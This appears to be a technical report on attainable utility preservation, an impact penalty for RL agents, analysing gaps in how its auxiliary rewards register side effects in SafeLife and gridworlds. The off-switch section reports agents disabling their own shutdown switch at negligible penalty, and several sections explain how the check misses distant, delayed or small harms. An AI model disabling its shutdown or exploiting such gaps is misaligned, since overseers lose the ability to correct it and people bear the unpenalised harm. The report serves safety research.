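| Agent's choice | Short route | Detour |

The agent takes the longer route only if the shorter one would destroy at least nine of the thirty outcomes. Even with a perfect estimate of the average penalty, it would destroy eight of them, over a quarter, to arrive two steps sooner.

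Protecting a single outcome would require a penalty weight of about 7.2, but the gridworld agent never finished its task at weights above 1. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues report that the agent became more conservative at a final weight of 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher weights.

In the gridworlds, reaching the goal also ended the episode, which incurred a penalty of $\lambda$. If the toy world worked the same way, the goal would be worth only 0.33 after the penalty, and a two-step delay would reduce that value by 0.0026. Both choices in the table would stay the same.

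Whether the agent is wrong to take the short route depends on what the designers want. If their true objective were another draw from the same distribution, the lost outcome would be their favorite only one time in thirty. The average harm would be 0.0011 per time step, and a sufficiently small penalty would be reasonable. But designers don't value outcomes at random, so their true objective might rate the lost outcome far above the other twenty-nine, for example if it is the only one in which a particular worker is unhurt.

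Turner proves that two actions have the same penalty, averaged over random rewards, if they leave structurally identical sets of options, every state's reward comes from the same distribution, and future rewards are barely discounted. In one of his examples, an agent stands at a junction with several dead ends. Entering any of them carries the same average penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

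### What happens as the set grows

A small auxiliary set gives a rough estimate of the average penalty, so the agent's choice depends on the draw. With one reward, the detour is worthwhile if the best available reward falls by more than $0.008/0.67$, or about 1.2%. Two things have to happen: the action must destroy the best outcome, and no surviving outcome can be within 1.2% of it. When the action destroys one outcome of thirty, the probability is

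$$\tfrac{1}{30}\times(1-0.012)^{29}\approx 0.024.$$

The single reward registers the small loss in one of 30 draws, but changes the agent's decision in only about one of 42. For the loss of fifteen outcomes, the same reasoning gives 42%. The table's decision figures for larger sets are approximate.

| Rewards in the set | Loss of 1 in 30 registers | Agent avoids it | Loss of 15 in 30 registers | Agent avoids it |
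|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 97% | 78% |
| 30 | 64% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A bigger set is better in every way for the large loss. For the small loss, going from one reward to thirty makes the loss about twenty times more likely to register but almost eliminates the chance that the agent avoids it. On average, one of the thirty rewards gives its highest reward to the lost outcome. That reward's value falls by about 0.03, but averaging over all thirty makes the change far smaller than what the agent loses by taking the detour.

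Adding more rewards of the same kind therefore makes the agent more consistent in avoiding the large loss and ignoring the small one. This dilution could have contributed to the poor results of larger reward sets in SafeLife.

Turner defines the *attainable utility distance* between two situations as the average absolute difference in attainable utility over the whole distribution of rewards. Up to constant factors, the AUP penalty is a *Monte Carlo estimate* of that distance, meaning an estimate from a random sample. More samples bring the estimate closer to the average, but if the average is low because few rewards register the loss, an accurate estimate will be low too.

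He also proves a bound on the sampling error. For rewards between 0 and 1, with Q-values rescaled to the same range, the probability that the change measured with $k$ sampled rewards differs from the average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The bound holds in any environment, but it is weak for sets of practical size. With thirty rewards, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the sampled change is within 0.25 of the average. That margin is eight times the average change for losing half the outcomes. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 18,400 rewards. The toy world is much less noisy than the worst case, and with thirty rewards the standard error for the loss of fifteen outcomes is about 0.009.

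### Why five rewards could be enough in a gridworld

The toy model could explain why five random rewards sufficed in the gridworlds. Those rewards assigned a number to every complete state of a level. Suppose a robot can stand in any of 15 positions and the world contains one fragile jig. There are 30 complete states, 15 with the jig intact and 15 with it broken. The robot can reach all 30 before it breaks the jig, but only 15 afterward. Five random rewards register this loss of half the states 97% of the time.

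The count works the same way with more objects. Ten independent breakable objects and 15 positions give 15,360 states, and breaking any one object halves the number that the robot can still reach. In Options, the level in which the short route wedges a crate into a corner, the agent loses every state in which the crate is somewhere else, which by the same rough count is at least half of the states.

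When each complete state has its own random reward, even a trivial permanent change counts as drastic. An indelible scratch on the floor, for example, halves the number of reachable states. The penalty therefore responds to irreversibility in general and is a poor measure of how much people would mind the change.

This bears on the correlation hypothesis, which Turner and colleagues inferred from the success of five rewards. In the toy world, five rewards are enough to register a drastic loss even though they are independent. Their attainable utilities share only the set of reachable outcomes, but halving that set lowers many of them at once. This is a form of correlation, and it supports the inference for large losses but not for small ones. When one outcome in a hundred disappears, 99% of reward functions keep the same attainable utility.

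The size of the world matters again once the agent has to act on the penalty. When the agent loses half the outcomes, the average scaled penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, because a larger world almost always contains a near-perfect substitute for whatever the agent destroyed. With $\lambda = 0.67$ and a two-step detour, this penalty falls below the reward lost by taking the detour at about 80 outcomes. If reaching the goal also incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, as in the gridworlds, this happens at about 250. In the example with ten breakable objects, the average penalty is only 0.00004, so the agent ignores the damage even though nearly every large set registers it.

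Much of this weakness comes from drawing rewards uniformly. Suppose each reward is instead 1 at a single random outcome and 0 everywhere else. The chance that a loss registers is the same as before, but when it does, no remaining outcome can substitute for the lost one, so the average scaled penalty is $f$ whatever the size of the world. Losing one outcome of thirty then has an average penalty of 0.022, which is enough to justify the detour. A sample of thirty such rewards would make the agent avoid the loss 64% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for uniform rewards.

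*Relative reachability*, an earlier impact measure that Turner and colleagues tested alongside AUP, uses one such reward for every state, so it registers whenever any state becomes unreachable. But it has to estimate reachability between every pair of states, which is impossible in a world with billions of them.

### Where real environments differ

In the toy world, a loss that spares the best outcome doesn't change attainable utility. In real environments it can, because the agent also collects reward on the way to that outcome. Turner proves that if two actions lead to different next states, or to different probabilities of next states, almost every reward function drawn from a continuous distribution gives them different attainable utilities. Nearly any complete-state reward therefore registers any immediate change of state. The toy model is better read as a guide to lasting losses, which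 keep reducing reward long after the first few steps.

Small lasting losses can be hard to distinguish from ordinary movement. Under the bound on reversible changes, a move between two neighboring states can change an attainable utility by up to 1. At $\gamma = 0.996$, permanently losing one of thirty outcomes changes the toy world's attainable utility by only 0.27 on average, so a harmless step could receive a larger penalty than a small permanent loss. Losing fifteen outcomes changes it by 7.6 on average, well above the maximum for a single reversible step.

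Rewards computed from shared features break the assumption that different outcomes have independent rewards. Suppose the thirty outcomes form fifteen pairs, and the two members of each pair look identical to the encoder and so have the same reward in every draw. If an action destroys one member of a pair, the other is an exact substitute, so the loss never registers. The formula gives a 64% chance of registering it with thirty rewards, but the true chance is zero with any number. Shared features can also make a loss easier to register. If all of an agent's good outcomes need electricity, cutting the power lowers the attainable utility under almost every reward, and one draw is probably enough.

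The auxiliary rewards can also resemble each other. In the extreme case, all five rewards are identical, and the set registers the loss of half the outcomes with probability 50%, instead of the 97% for five independent rewards. Real sets will usually fall in between, so the number of rewards can overstate how many independent chances there are to register a loss.

Finally, real outcomes lie at different distances from the agent. Suppose 29 outcomes are one step away and the thirtieth is $j$ steps farther, with no reward along the way. The distant outcome is the best one with probability $\gamma^{29j}/30$. With ten extra steps and $\gamma = 0.996$, this is about 1 in 96, compared with 1 in 30 if it were as close as the others. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the discount factor in the SafeLife experiments, it is about 1 in 200,000. Even a short extra distance can make a random reward very unlikely to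 register a loss if the agent has closer alternatives.

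## Choosing features and drawing rewards from them

When a world has too many states to give each its own random reward, a designer computes rewards from a limited number of features, so states with the same features always get the same reward. In SafeLife, the features came from a picture of the game, and most of the steps between the picture and the reward permanently erased some differences between states.

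### From a game screen to one number

Turner and colleagues started from a rendered screen of 350 × 350 pixels in three color channels, or 367,500 numbers. They shrank it by *average pooling*, which replaces each block of pixels with the block's mean, and converted it to grayscale. The encoder then compressed the result into one number.

The screen almost certainly showed the agent's surroundings, not a fixed map of the level. The agent observes a window of 25 × 25 cells centered on itself, and 350 pixels is 25 cells at 14 pixels each. A change outside the window can't affect the reward until the agent comes near it.

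A less obvious problem with centering the window is that walking changes far more of the picture than breaking something does. The agent stays in the middle, so each step it takes shifts everything else by one cell. If a quarter of the 625 cells are lit, scattered at random, this report calculates that one step changes about 234 cells, while destroying a 2×2 green block changes four.

Average pooling erases position within a block. If a block covers 2×2 cells, one living cell gives the same mean wherever in the block it sits. Pooling also weakens the signal from small objects. An object that fills a sixteenth of a block changes the block's value by a sixteenth of the object's contrast with the background. The paper doesn't give the block size, so it's hard to say how much of a green pattern's shape survived.

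The conversion to gray removes color, which in SafeLife distinguishes the cells the agent should remove from the cells it should leave alone. One common formula for intensity is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which gives 0.29 for both a pure green at half strength and a pure red at 98% strength. Whether SafeLife's reds and greens end up that close depends on the shades and the formula. If they do, this could be one reason AUP did so little on prune-still-easy, where the agent has to remove red cells without harming green ones. This is a guess, but anybody with the game's color table could check it.

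The policy for the actual task learned from SafeLife's internal representation of the cells, not from the gray picture, so the agent can tell apart states that have the same auxiliary reward.

### Why an autoencoder keeps what varies most

The most drastic step is compressing each frame to one number. The decoder has to reconstruct the frame from that number, so training favors a number that tracks whatever differs most from frame to frame.

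*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves this exactly for linear networks. When a variational autoencoder's encoder and decoder can only take weighted sums, the best network recovers the *principal components* of its training data. The first principal component is the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the images. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A code with one dimension contains only the first component.

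An invented example shows how completely this can exclude a small object. Take gray frames of 625 pixels, one per cell, with two independent things going on:

- A region of 200 pixels has brightness 0.25 in half the frames and 0.75 in the other half. Each pixel has a variance of 0.0625, and because all 200 change together, the variance along their shared direction is 200 × 0.0625 = 12.5.
- A fragile block of four pixels is fully lit in half the frames and dark in the others. Its variance is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

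The first principal component consists entirely of the large region. Its weight on the block is zero, so the code is the same whether the block is whole or destroyed. If the block is broken in only one frame in a hundred, its variance drops to 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04, and hundreds of trivial variations could rank ahead of it.

Adding dimensions to the code doesn't guarantee that it will represent the block. The model that Lucas and colleagues analyze includes a noise level, the amount of pixel variation that the decoder treats as random. If the designer fixes this level too high, the code can omit any direction whose variance is below it, even when the code has spare dimensions. They found a similar pattern in deep, nonlinear networks. With 200 dimensions trained on images of handwritten digits, 90% of the dimensions carried almost no information at a noise variance of 10, compared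 with 27% at 1 and none at 0.01. The trend was less regular on photographs of faces, with 81% at 10, 3% at 1, 33% at 0.1 and none at 0.01.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to SafeLife's encoder, which was deep and used a different model of pixel noise. A deep network could in principle pack several features into one number, but a variational autoencoder adds noise to the code before decoding it, which blurs neighboring values together and limits how much information fits. A good first guess is that the number tracked whatever varied most. Given the centered window, that would be something like where the agent stood and in which level.

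Variation can also be irrelevant. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) points out that a reconstruction objective encourages a network to encode noise and other irrelevant detail if that helps reproduce the input. SafeLife's spawners produce this kind of variation by scattering yellow cells at random. Yet AUP did well on the task with spawners, so either the number it used as its auxiliary reward tracked more than the yellow cells or the improvement had another cause.

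### Tests of small objects in learned codes

Atari games allow a direct measurement of what an encoder captures, because the console's memory records where every object is. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used that memory to label frames from 22 games. The frames came from agents acting at random, as in the first phase of AUP's training. The team trained encoders by several methods to turn each frame into a code of 256 numbers, then froze them and trained simple linear classifiers to recover each label from the code. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

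| What the classifier had to recover | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | VAE | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the agent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

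For small objects such as balls and missiles, the variational autoencoder (VAE) did no better than a network with random weights, and barely better than a constant guess. Its encoding had 256 numbers, compared with one in SafeLife. Anand and colleagues think the likely reason is that a model trained to reproduce every pixel is penalized little for getting a small object's few pixels wrong. Their own method, ST-DIM, trains the encoder to match small patches of one frame with the next frame instead of reconstructing frames, so a patch with a ball in it counts as much as a patch of sky.

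These scores understate what reconstruction can do now. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that newer systems trained on reconstruction capture Atari almost perfectly because its objects stand out sharply from the background. SafeLife's graphics are simple too. But in Hollow Knight, a visually busier game, one of those newer systems redrew the scenery accurately and left out the player's character and the boss it was fighting.

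Zhang and colleagues fixed this by having a person mark the important objects in 6 to 12 frames. A pretrained vision network then tracked those objects, and the average Atari score rose from 114% to 135% of the human level. Nearly all of the gain came from games in which the network could track every relevant object. Using this method in an impact measure would require someone to specify in advance which objects matter, and it would not help with any object left unmarked. AUP was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

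Small print is another test of fine detail. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) passed images containing text through encoders and decoders, then checked whether a text-recognition program could still read each word. At 256 × 256 pixels, the program read 86% of small words in images that had only been shrunk and enlarged again.

| Encoder | Small words still readable | Large words still readable |
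|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86% | 98% |
| FLUX.1 | 51% | 95% |
| SD-XL | 7% | 71% |
| TiTok | 0.05% | 0.17% |

TiTok is the most heavily compressed of the four. Adding 230,000 text-rich images to the training data of two other encoders hardly raised the share of small words they kept, from 2.99% to 3.42% for one and from 0.02% to 0.09% for the other. VA-VAE beat UniTok on all four standard image-quality scores but kept only half as many small words, 7% against 14%. A designer who picks an encoder by its overall reconstruction error could therefore choose one that loses more of the details that matter.

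The best encoders have improved since. On the same test, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *RoAR-VAE* that their own encoder kept 69% of small words and FLUX.2 kept 67%. They also tested encoders designed to produce codes that a second network can easily learn from. The codes from one of these, VTP, were easier to learn from than FLUX.1's but kept only 0.14% of small words. RoAR-VAE did well on both measures, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them, but its code for one small image contains 32,768 numbers and still loses three small words in ten.

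This bears on SafeLife because Turner's team chose their encoder for ease of learning. When a reviewer of the SafeLife paper asked why the rewards should come from a VAE, the team answered that the VAE gave enough structure to learn the auxiliary Q-function quickly. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it has nothing to do with which side effects the reward detects.

Encoders trained without reconstruction can also miss features that matter to the task. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the encoder learns by predicting its own future codes instead of pixels. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a JEPA trained on a scene with two balls, one of which the agent controls. Distances between codes had a correlation of 0.40 with differences in the other ball's position, but −0.0008 with differences in the controlled ball's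 position, although the task required both positions. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports that such codes don't reliably reveal all of a robot's own physical state.

Anand and colleagues found such a failure in the game Boxing. CPC, a method that learns by matching present frames with future ones, encoded the clock well (0.79) and the boxers' positions badly (0.04 to 0.19). The clock alone made the frames easy to match. This failure would be especially bad for AUP, because the agent's actions don't affect the time. If an auxiliary reward were computed from the clock, every action would have the same Q-value as doing nothing, and the penalty would always be zero.

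### One death in a crowd

In an online discussion of the SafeLife results, a reader objected that the method probably can't deal with very small changes that matter a lot, because the autoencoder wouldn't pick them up and the Q-values would hardly move. The reader's example was a world with a great many people, where you still don't want the agent to kill one of them.

Turner replied that he didn't understand what the autoencoder was doing well enough to make a prediction, except that smaller changes to an agent's attainable utilities are harder to detect. He thought distance would be the bigger problem.

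The objection concerns changes that are small in the picture, but the reply concerns changes that are small in attainable utility, and a change can be small in only one of these senses. Flipping a factory's main switch changes a few pixels now, but it determines what thousands of later frames look like, so an accurate Q-function would reflect it. The red and green cells look alike in gray, but if one kind later spreads and the other doesn't, their Q-values can differ even while their rewards are equal. A change goes permanently undetected only if it leaves the agent's possible future codes unchanged.

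One death in a crowd could easily be such a change. If the code tracks the size of a crowd of 200, one death changes it by 1/200 as much as losing everyone would, and if it tracks the weather, the death doesn't change it. The rest of the scene goes on as before. So the reader was right about harms that stay visually small. SafeLife is a lenient test for such harms because small disturbances there can grow into large ones.

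### What random exploration leaves out

The encoder also depends on its training frames. Turner and colleagues collected 12,500 frames in each of the eight levels, all by taking random actions. A state that random actions never reach adds no variance to the training data, and training doesn't determine what number the encoder gives it.

Random actions rarely produce effects that take several deliberate steps. Suppose an effect requires a specific sequence of six actions, with nine actions available at each step. Random actions have a 1 in 531,441 chance of producing it per attempt, and about a 17% chance of producing it at least once in 100,000 attempts. A competent agent that benefits from the sequence might carry it out in every episode. The encoder would then assign rewards to images unlike any in its training data.

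In SafeLife this probably did limited harm. An agent that creates and destroys cells at random will break a lot of green patterns, so the training frames likely included many broken ones. A factory robot couldn't collect its data that way. Another reviewer noted that a long period of random exploration may not be feasible in more realistic settings. A trained agent could collect the frames instead, but this may not help with small objects, because Anand and colleagues found similar trends when they switched from random agents to trained ones.

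### Weights between 0 and 1

With a code of several dimensions, a designer still has to turn it into rewards. Turner and colleagues did this by drawing a weight for each dimension uniformly between 0 and 1 and adding up the weighted values. If the code of state $s$ is $z_1(s), \dots, z_Z(s)$, where $Z$ is the number of dimensions, one auxiliary reward is

$$R_w(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{Z} w_j\, z_j(s).$$

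All the weights are positive, so the draws all point in roughly the same direction, and the sample is narrower than it looks. The following calculation, made for this report, shows how closely the draws align.

The cosine of the angle between two lists of weights $u$ and $v$ measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a uniform draw between 0 and 1, the average of $u_j v_j$ is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and the average of $u_j^2$ is $\tfrac13$. With many dimensions, therefore,

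$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}} \approx \frac{Z/4}{Z/3} = 0.75.$$

The same reasoning gives a cosine of about 0.87 between any draw and the vector of equal weights, so every reward lies about 30 degrees from that direction. Any two rewards lie about 41 degrees apart. This angle hardly varies between draws, and at 64 dimensions the standard deviation of its cosine is 0.04.

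If the dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally, as VAE training encourages, the cosine is also the correlation between the two rewards across states. Averaging eight rewards with a pairwise correlation of 0.75 reduces chance variation about as much as averaging 1.3 independent ones. Eight rewards drawn this way are therefore much closer to eight copies of one reward than to eight separate chances of registering a loss.

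The shared direction also determines which changes affect the reward most. If an action raises all 64 dimensions by the same amount $\delta$, the reward changes by $32\delta$ on average, and by nearly that much in every draw. If another action raises 32 dimensions by $\delta$ and lowers the other 32 by $\delta$, the code moves just as far, but the average change in reward is zero. The typical change in a single draw is $2.3\delta$, about one-fourteenth of the change from the first action.

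For a VAE, the shared direction, "all dimensions up", is an arbitrary mixture. Training would work equally well with any dimension's sign reversed, so the network's initial weights determine which way each one points. Drawing new reward weights for the same encoder mostly reproduces that mixture, but retraining the encoder from a different start can give a different one.

For raw pixels, the direction does have a meaning. The random-projection variant applied its weights, also between 0 and 1, directly to the shrunken gray image. Equal weights on every pixel would measure the screen's total brightness, so the variant's reward mostly measured brightness, with some random variation in how much each part of the screen counted.

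Brightness is a poor measure of damage in SafeLife. Moving a lit cell barely changes the brightness. Destroying a green block lowers it, but the agent can create living cells, so within a few steps it can restore the brightness without restoring the pattern. On prune-still-easy, removing a red cell as instructed and destroying a green one by accident both darken the screen, which may be why the brightness variant achieved nothing there. The variant did halve side effects on append-spawn, so a crude reward can still be useful.

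Drawing weights symmetrically around zero, for example between −1 and 1, removes the shared direction without extra computation. The average cosine between two draws is then zero, and at 64 dimensions the cosine is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. This makes the rewards differ from each other, but it can't recover information the encoder has discarded.

### The sweep over features, rewards and levels

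On append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues varied the main settings to see which mattered. The default was one latent dimension, one reward and eight levels, with a final penalty weight of 0.1. They trained each setting fifteen times, five times on each of three sets of levels, and averaged over the last 100 episodes.

| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 1, 4, 16, 64 | More dimensions usually meant more side effects |
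| Auxiliary rewards | 1, 2, 4, 8 | One did well; four and eight did poorly |
| Levels | 8, 16, 32, unlimited | More levels tended to mean more side effects |

Turner and colleagues tried every combination of dimensions and levels, but varied the number of rewards only while the other settings were at their defaults. With a single dimension, agents also earned less reward as the number of levels grew. They suspect that one number can't properly encode so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. This fits the main exception to the general pattern, in which 16 dimensions with unlimited levels could potentially cut side effects significantly without reducing reward.

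The sweep never tested a wide auxiliary set, so the table is not evidence that a wider set is no better than a narrow one.

The default is one latent dimension, which makes the auxiliary reward simply the encoder's output. Under the stated settings, the sets of two, four and eight rewards were therefore copies of the same reward. An appendix describes drawing a weight between 0 and 1 for each reward, but with a single dimension this changes only the size of each copy. Apart from size, the copies differed only in their Q-networks, which the team trained separately. Dilution by unrelated rewards, the problem that averaging causes in the toy worlds, can't explain the poor results, because identical rewards register the same losses. If the appendix is right, the copies would have averaged about half the size of the encoder's output, which would weaken the penalty. Differences between the Q-networks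 could also have contributed. These runs don't show what four or eight different rewards would do.

The runs with more dimensions have a similar limitation, because each used only one reward. Going from 1 dimension to 64 replaced the feature that best summarizes the screen with an arbitrary weighted sum of 64 features, many of them probably minor. This changes what the penalty measures, but it still measures only one quantity.

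Turner and colleagues attribute the worse results to poorly learned Q-functions. They trained an agent on auxiliary rewards with 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions, and the rewards with more dimensions were harder to learn in the same million steps. This evidence is indirect, because the rewards have different scales, so only the slopes of the learning curves are comparable, and a slow rise in reward doesn't show how wrong the Q-values were.

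One reviewer argued that if more dimensions also make the Q-function worse, the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra dimensions from that of the bad estimates. This seems right. The extra features might have been harmless, or even helpful, with learning errors hiding it, or the mixture might have been a bad measure of damage that no amount of training would improve. To tell these apart, someone would have to train the Q-functions until they all predict future reward equally well before comparing side effects.

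The size of the reward also changed. If the latent dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, a sum with weights between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{Z/3}$, or 4.6 at 64 dimensions. The penalty grows in proportion, so a nominal weight of 0.1 acts more like 0.46. Raising the weight to about that level made the one-dimensional agent more cautious, so the higher-dimensional agents probably caused more side effects despite a stronger penalty. This suggests that the penalty became less accurate, not merely too weak, which is consistent with either bad Q-values or a bad mixture of features.

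The sweep suggests that one well-learned auxiliary reward can beat one badly learned one. It does not give someone building an auxiliary set a reason to avoid adding rewards that measure different things.

### Using the primary reward as the auxiliary reward

The most informative test of whether the choice of reward matters is not in the published paper. At a reviewer's suggestion, Turner's team used the primary reward itself as the auxiliary reward. The resulting agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as PPO, the agent with no penalty. Their explanation was that changes in the attainable primary reward didn't correlate with side effects.

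Green cells are worth no points, so an agent can usually score just as well after destroying a green pattern. The loss then adds nothing to the penalty, which makes this a complete coverage gap in training.

The control also makes it less likely that AUP succeeded merely because any penalty on changes in attainable utility makes agents more careful, perhaps by slowing them down or by acting as reward shaping. If that were the reason, the control's penalty should have helped too. The encoder's reward presumably worked better because it depended on the green cells or on things that are disrupted along with them.

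The result is also evidence against a strong form of the correlation hypothesis, namely that breaking a pattern lowers attainable utility under nearly every reward function. SafeLife's designers deliberately made the primary reward insensitive to green cells, so it is not typical of randomly drawn reward functions. But a reward computed from a few image features could be just as insensitive by accident. The team reported the control in two sentences, without figures or the name of the task, so it deserves less weight than the main experiments, though it would be easy to repeat.

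## Effects that are far away, delayed or fall on others

Even an encoder that captured every detail of a scene would leave coverage gaps, because AUP's penalty depends only on how much auxiliary reward the agent itself could later collect. Serious damage can leave that amount almost unchanged if it happens far away, if the agent still has time to prevent it, or if someone else bears the loss.

### Distance

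Suppose a maintenance robot opens a sluice gate and floods a field downstream. One of its auxiliary reward functions gives reward for standing on dry ground in that field. The robot would have to travel there to collect this reward, and discounting shrinks it with every step.

| Distance | Share of reward left at $\gamma = 0.97$ (SafeLife) | At $\gamma = 0.996$ (gridworlds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 22% | 82% |
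| 100 steps | 5% | 67% |
| 200 steps | 0.2% | 45% |
| A mile, at one meter per step | Practically nothing | 0.2% |

Permanent damage affects reward at every later step, so totals are a better guide. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, an effect that makes no difference to the agent for the first $k$ steps can change an attainable utility by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, this limit is 33.3 for an effect right next to the agent, 1.59 at 100 steps and 0.075 at 200. An ordinary, reversible step can change an attainable utility by up to 1, so total destruction more than about 115 steps away could carry a smaller penalty than a harmless step. At $\gamma = 0.996$, that distance is about 1,380 steps. Typical changes are well below these limits, because a random reward rarely makes a distant outcome the best one when others are close by.

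Turner called distance a bigger problem than visually small changes. His example was a free-ranging robot that has a big impact a mile away, which may not show up in any of its auxiliary values. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues leave the problem of "spatially distant effects" to future work. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal it because a SafeLife agent can create or destroy only the cells next to it, so the damage starts within its reach, even if it later spreads.

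In a note added to his post *Attainable Utility Preservation* in June 2021, Turner wrote that he still expected AUP to solve much of the side-effect problem for agents below human level that physically handle nearby objects and serve a single person. He expected trouble in "non-embodied domains". For a program that sends messages, the number of steps to the damage is the wrong measure. One email can set off events in another country, and these register only if they ever change something that the auxiliary rewards measure.

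### Choosing the discount factor

The obvious remedy is a higher $\gamma$. If the agent moves one meter per step, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9996 for reward a mile away to keep half its value. But a Q-value then depends on what happens over thousands of steps, and the agent needs enough experience to estimate all of it. The horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 33 steps at 0.97, 250 at 0.996 and 2,500 at 0.9996.

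In the gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues got the best results on the Options level with a $\gamma$ of about 0.996. Low values heavily penalized ordinary movement. Performance fell as $\gamma$ approached 1, which they attributed to the extra experience needed to learn the auxiliary Q-values, even though the level was tiny compared with anything in SafeLife.

The SafeLife experiments used $\gamma = 0.97$ for both the task and the auxiliary Q-function. The penalty formula doesn't require the two values to match, so a designer could give the auxiliary rewards a longer horizon than the task. The SafeLife sweep didn't vary $\gamma$, so whether this would help is an open question.

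### The off-switch and the one-step comparison

Discounting shrinks a delayed effect just as it shrinks a distant one. Delay also causes a separate problem that remains even when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The Q-value of an action is calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for the auxiliary reward from the next step onward, but the agent actually goes on with its task.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the agent is running. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. If it disables the switch immediately, it runs forever, and the Q-value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does nothing, it still has one step left, and the best policy for the auxiliary reward uses that step to disable the switch. The paper gives the no-op a Q-value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the change is

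$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=1.$$

A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. After division by the no-op value and multiplication by the usual penalty weight of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003. Reaching the goal earns 1. (By the paper's own definitions the agent is still running while it waits, so the change should arguably be 0, which makes the gap slightly worse.)

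This is why the AUP agent that learned without a model failed the Correction level. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1, and a weight that high kept it from ever going to the goal.

The version that passed compared the auxiliary Q-values at the end of two simulated futures, usually called *inaction rollouts*. In the off-switch example, the agent in one rollout disables the switch and then does nothing until step nine. In the other, it does nothing the whole time. The agent is running at the end of the first and off at the end of the second, so the penalty reflects the full 250. The exact length of the rollouts made no difference in the gridworlds, as long as they included the relevant event.

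Rollouts require a model that can predict far enough ahead for an action's consequences to appear. The gridworld planners had perfect models, but a learned model makes errors that accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 99% and never recovers from an error, it gets all nine steps of a nine-step rollout right 91% of the time, but all 200 steps of a longer one only 13% of the time. The model also has to represent whatever the action harms, so one that predicts only an encoder's future codes can't recover what those codes leave out. In SafeLife, where patterns evolve chaotically and spawners act at random, Turner's team used the one-step comparison without a model. Their result therefore doesn't show that AUP can handle this kind of delay in a large environment.

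### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so a comparison with inaction at that moment gives no penalty. AUP would still penalize the drop itself if it used an exact Q-function for a reward that depends on the vase. No policy could catch the vase, so the Q-value would fall as soon as the agent let go. The one-step comparison fails when the agent could still prevent the damage after acting but then doesn't.

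Their second example fits that description. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. Once it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. Suppose the auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step on which the vase is intact. At $\gamma = 0.97$, an intact vase is worth 33.3 and a broken one nothing. The penalties before multiplication by $\lambda$, calculated here from the AUP formula, are:

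| Action | One-step comparison | Simulated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0 | 33.3 |
| Walk away, leaving it open | 0 | 0 |
| Close it before walking away | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| **Whole trip, door left open** | 0 | 33.3 |
| **Whole trip, door closed** | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Under the one-step comparison, opening the door incurs no penalty because the best policy for the vase would close it at once. A step later, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would prevent this, but AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the agent gets a larger penalty for closing the door than for walking away. Rollouts add a penalty for opening the door, which might keep the agent at home, but an agent that goes out still does better to leave the door open. If AUP penalized only losses, closing the door would incur no penalty, but the agent would still have no reason to do it.

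Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the current situation with one in which the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would be intact if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has a reason to close the door. However, an AUP variant with this baseline failed Offset, the conveyor-belt level. It rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

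On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested two ways to tell these cases apart. The method could treat the wind differently from people's actions, or treat steps toward a goal differently from the goal itself. Turner thought either might be good enough for practical purposes, but he expected both to get messy and leave exploitable edge cases. He said he didn't yet understand exactly what goes wrong.

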